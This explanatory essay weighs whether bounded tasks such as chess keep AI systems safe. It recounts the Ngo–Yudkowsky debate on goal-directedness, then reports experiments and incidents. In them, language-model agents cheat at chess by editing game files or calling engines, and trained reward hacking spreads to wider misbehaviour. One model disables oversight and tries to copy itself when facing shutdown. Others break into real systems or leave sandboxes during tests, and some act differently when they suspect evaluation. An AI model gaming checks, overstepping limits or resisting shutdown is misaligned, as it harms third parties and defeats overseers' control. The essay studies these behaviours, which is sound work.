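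A MIRI employee who had worked on "The Problem" replied that chess systems do pursue goals, but are safe "because they're not very general". They have so few possible outputs that anyone could list them all in advance and confirm that none is lethal, as with AlphaZero's 4,672 moves, but this can't be done for a general system. "The Problem" had used chess only to show that machines can outdo humans at a cognitive task and pursue one goal over many steps.

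The author was not persuaded that the number of possible outputs matters. A language model can produce almost any text, but the author expected that training one to be good at chess would improve its play without making it want to win.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "goal", which the author complains "The Problem" uses some 80 times without defining. For the author, a system has a goal if a simple description predicts what it does. "Trying to win" predicts an engine's moves very well but wrongly predicts that it would do other things to help itself win. Soares uses a weaker, behavioural sense in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A program that can win however its opponent moves reliably steers the board towards checkmate, and to Soares that already resembles wanting.

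Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the consequences of each move, and the other looks up the right move in a huge table. They play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly and the second is hopeless. AlphaZero would fall somewhere in between. Under reversed rules, its search would score finished games correctly, but its network would still evaluate unfinished positions as if the game were ordinary chess.

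Neither side expects an engine to do anything off the board, so observing engines cannot settle the argument. They disagree about general systems. MIRI thinks an AI whose domain is the real world would be as relentless there as Stockfish is at chess. The author replies that nobody has shown why training should produce a goal that extends so far. This is a fair challenge, but a weaker one for a system whose training rewards it for getting results in the real world. The two sides were closer to agreement on theorem-provers. The MIRI employee guessed that the vast majority of them would be safe even under heavy optimisation, and the author hoped that people could use one to help align more general systems.

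### Ngo's list of tasks

Ngo made his best case in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the post, Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and most ways of doing that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and the ranking considers only success. This holds whether an AI carries out the plan or only writes it down.

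Ngo asked what happens to the argument if "cure cancer" is replaced with another task. His substitutes, roughly from easiest to hardest, included winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. He wrote that the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. Its structure is the same for every task, so something else must explain why curing cancer would be one of the dangerous ones. Humans need a lot of initiative to cure a disease. They are also poorly built for abstract thought, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess.

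One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and running a billion-dollar company is hard and entangled with the world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the line should fall there rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold but thought that building a real product in a competitive industry must be beyond it, since an AI that can outwit competitors is not far from realising it could outwit people in general.

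In other replies, commenters argued that even chess isn't safe. One wrote that a person who had to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish rather than study the game, and that a powerful general AI told to be the best player might gather resources and get rid of its rivals. Another imagined an optimiser that drugs the grandmaster. A third imagined the AI suggesting a friendly question about the grandmaster's recent trip to Madrid, to hint that it knows about an affair.

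Ngo did not dispute that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous. Such a system would misbehave on almost any task, so its misbehaviour at chess would not be evidence about chess in particular. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. More agentic systems might do the tasks better, but if less agentic ones can do them very well, there is no strong reason to expect selection for good performance to produce dangerous ones.

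As an analogy, Ngo imagined watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, because their intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that AI would have the opposite strengths and do groundbreaking science while still being comparatively bad at seizing power. One commenter objected that humans may have conquered the world first only because they cared about it more, and that a fair comparison would need a history in which mathematics was humanity's main aim.

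Ngo accepted that AI systems would at some point become general enough to take over, even if that was not what they did best. His hope depends on AI being able to do a pivotal task before then, and he did not show that such a task exists. Yudkowsky said that an AI with the intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that he worried more about one at Einstein's level. Ngo found it suspicious that this line put most people on the safe side and Einstein on the other. Yudkowsky gave no measurement that would show which side curing cancer falls on, and chess is too far below the line to help locate it.

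## What general AI models do when given a bounded task

Researchers have had general language models play chess, and some of the models tried to win by interfering with the game. A chess engine cannot do this because it can only output moves, whereas a language model working as an agent can also read files, run commands and write programs. The task is just as bounded and only the player has changed, so these experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of Yudkowsky's reply that more general systems would differ.

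### The Palisade experiment

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, suspected that reinforcement learning makes models more relentless in getting around obstacles, even when people don't want them to. In January and February 2025 it had language models play Stockfish, and it published the results as *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Specification gaming means following the letter of an instruction in a way its author did not intend.

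Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that each model played black and entered its moves through a command line, which also gave it access to the files that ran the game. Before each move, the model could reason in a scratchpad that the researchers could read. The researchers told it to win, although its opponent, the chess engine Stockfish, was much stronger than any of the models.

While losing one game, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the board position, giving itself an overwhelming advantage, and Stockfish resigned. In other games, models consulted a copy of Stockfish or overwrote the game's scripts.

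Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. According to TIME, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, didn't try. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, called the figures approximate, because companies change their models without telling users. The rate for o1-preview had been higher in preliminary tests, and OpenAI may have tightened its guardrails since then.

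When Palisade Research repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI model, the effect was larger. The behaviour had appeared in o1-preview but was absent in o1, so it is hard to explain simply by growing ability.

### Was the test fair?

Critics of the study pointed out that the models had almost no honest way to do what they were told. They also thought the setup practically invited tampering. The instructions encouraged a model to look around before playing, and nothing mentioned a tournament or a measurement of chess skill. Editing a game file isn't cheating in itself, since programmers do it for good reasons, such as checking that an engine resigns when it should.

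The study's defenders answered that the models, like everyone else, know the rules of chess, and that most models left the files alone under the same instructions. The second point is weaker than it looks, since some models may not have found the trick. A better reply is that o3 still tampered with the files when the researchers removed the invitation to look around.

In a later experiment, changing one sentence of the prompt made models cheat much less. In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a test in which newer models played Stockfish with another chess engine within reach, and any request to that engine during the game counted as cheating. The prompt said the test would measure a model's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test, then replaced that sentence with one about measuring chess ability "with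 other players". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games under the original wording and 15% under the new one. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the rate fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only twenty games, but the drops are too large to dismiss. Much of the cheating in tests like Palisade's is probably a reaction to being asked to beat an opponent the model has no real chance of beating.

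In the board games Phan and colleagues designed themselves, the model plays chess or Go from a favourable position against another language model, so it can expect to win honestly. A configuration file shows that an engine is available, but using it counts as cheating. The table gives the cheating rates, along with each model's average over ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and office work.

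| Model | Cheating at board games | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Grok 4.7 turned to the engine in every game, even though it started ahead. The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's software with a general-purpose version, GPT-6 Astra's rate at board games rose from 25% to 57.5%. The same kind of change lowered Kimi K3's rate from about 31% to 14%.

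Phan and colleagues also tried adding "Don't cheat!" to the chess prompt. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then stopped cheating, so they may have cheated earlier because they misjudged what the user would allow. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games, which an ambiguous prompt can hardly explain.

Another variation on Palisade's setup gave models an honest way to win. They could buy hints about the best move, in chess or in a larger version of noughts and crosses, but each hint lost them points. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro mostly bought hints when the deduction was small and tampered more often as it grew. They almost never bought a hint when the deduction made winning with it no better than losing. The toy program in the earlier calculation would behave roughly this way if cheating were one of the options it compared.

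### Is cheating at chess power-seeking?

A model that calls on a chess engine is acquiring computing power to help it win, which fits the definition of power-seeking. One of Ngo's commenters had expected something like this. But the model gains very little power and has no use for it after the game. No model in these chess experiments was seen gathering resources for later or trying to stay in control of anything.

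Palisade's researchers wrote that "we are not there yet" when discussing a *Terminator*-style takeover. Klein reported in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that when the researchers were asked why cheating matters, given that most people would cheat to win if they could, they said they want AI systems to be trustworthy.

The more serious worry is that a model which learns to cheat at one thing will misbehave at others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports on training GPT-4o with 6,000 invented answers to coding problems that passed their tests dishonestly, by altering or skipping the tests or writing in the expected results. Using three sets of questions about deception, the researchers found some misbehaviour outside coding. A pattern inside the network associated with misalignment also became more active, though less so than in models trained on openly bad advice.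 Phan and colleagues cite a stronger result from Anthropic in 2026, in which agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked other organisations' systems, in simulation, to earn more reward.

There is also some evidence of behaviour like that of Omohundro's imaginary robot. TIME described a test from December 2024 in which o1-preview, faced with deactivation, disabled its oversight mechanisms and tried unsuccessfully to copy itself to a new server. The researchers had staged the situation, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it shows that a language model can represent its own shutdown and act on it, which AlphaZero can't.

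Honest play in a bounded game is also a poor guide to how a general model behaves elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never touched the engine in CheatBench's board games but had one of the highest cheating averages overall. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at the board games but cheated in every office task.

### Bounded assignments and real systems

In a pre-release test in July 2026, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to solve a hacking challenge. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and later identified reward gaming as one of the causes of the attack.

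Anthropic found similar cases among its own models. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude also took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of those cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet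 access for all its internal evaluations.

These assignments were bounded in that a person had set a limited task. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the safety of bounded tasks would come from the bounds themselves, as it does in a chess engine. Here the limits existed mainly in the instructions and in the testers' beliefs about the network. The models seem to have had no goal beyond finishing the task, and that goal was enough to lead them into other people's computers. This supports Yudkowsky's point about general search more than it supports any story about AI with grand ambitions.

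Newer results are more encouraging for Ngo, who hoped that training could give capable systems limits of their own. Anthropic has tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

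The rate fell to less than a twelfth in a model that is better at finding security flaws, whereas it should have risen if the urge to overstep came automatically with ability. Something about the newer model itself, most likely its training, makes it overstep less often. Anthropic did not take options away, as the designers of a chess engine do, since the test works only if a model can still get out. CheatBench partly supports this, because Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest average of the nine models. But at the companies that make GPT-5 and Gemini, agents behaved worse as they became more capable, at least for a while. On four tasks that Phan and colleagues used for a comparison over time, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer opportunities to cheat than three newer models from the same companies, and took fewer of those they found.

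Mythos 5.2 is also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tried a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that stays in the sandbox because it suspects a test might leave when it has no such suspicion, and the 3.1% figure does not distinguish this from restraint that would hold outside a test. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but it rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested.

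In CheatBench, models cheated more often in runs where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty (74.6%) than in the other runs (62.3%). That may be because a model has to find the bait before it can suspect it or take it. The fall from 39% for Mythos 5.2 is evidence that training can change how a general model behaves in tests. It is still unknown how much of that change carries over to ordinary use, and Anthropic says the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

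### The forecasts of 2021

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said he discovered it "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

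Ngo and Yudkowsky had both allowed for such a proof, so it doesn't favour either of them. The same is true of much of the progress in programming, since neither man had made programming the test. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Yudkowsky's test was nanomachinery, and these achievements don't settle it.

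Ngo's list of solved challenges began with programs that could do one thing, and the natural next entry would have been a specialised theorem-prover that was useless for everything else. The system that succeeded, Claude, is a general language model that also writes software and operates computers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased research version had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a bound on a related problem. Alpöge guided the search for the full proof, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

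Ngo can fairly say that this is still less generality than most people thought the problem would need, since a human mathematician had to guide the work. Yudkowsky had doubted that systems built like GPT could reach human depth, and Claude belongs to the same broad family, with extensive reinforcement learning added. But the proof breaks the analogy with chess, because Claude is not confined to mathematics as AlphaZero is to board games. People who use Claude for proofs have to rely on its training and the controls around it.

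General models are not especially good at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a language model trained for the game finished more than 450 rating points above Google's Gemini and more than 600 above OpenAI's Sol. General models can tamper with a game because of their breadth, and they bring the same breadth to mathematics. One of Ngo's commenters had classed the Riemann hypothesis as hard but isolated from the world. Phan and colleagues gave agents open mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and planted what looked like someone else's finished proof nearby. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best behaved of the nine models overall, tried to get the planted proof in 62% of its attempts.
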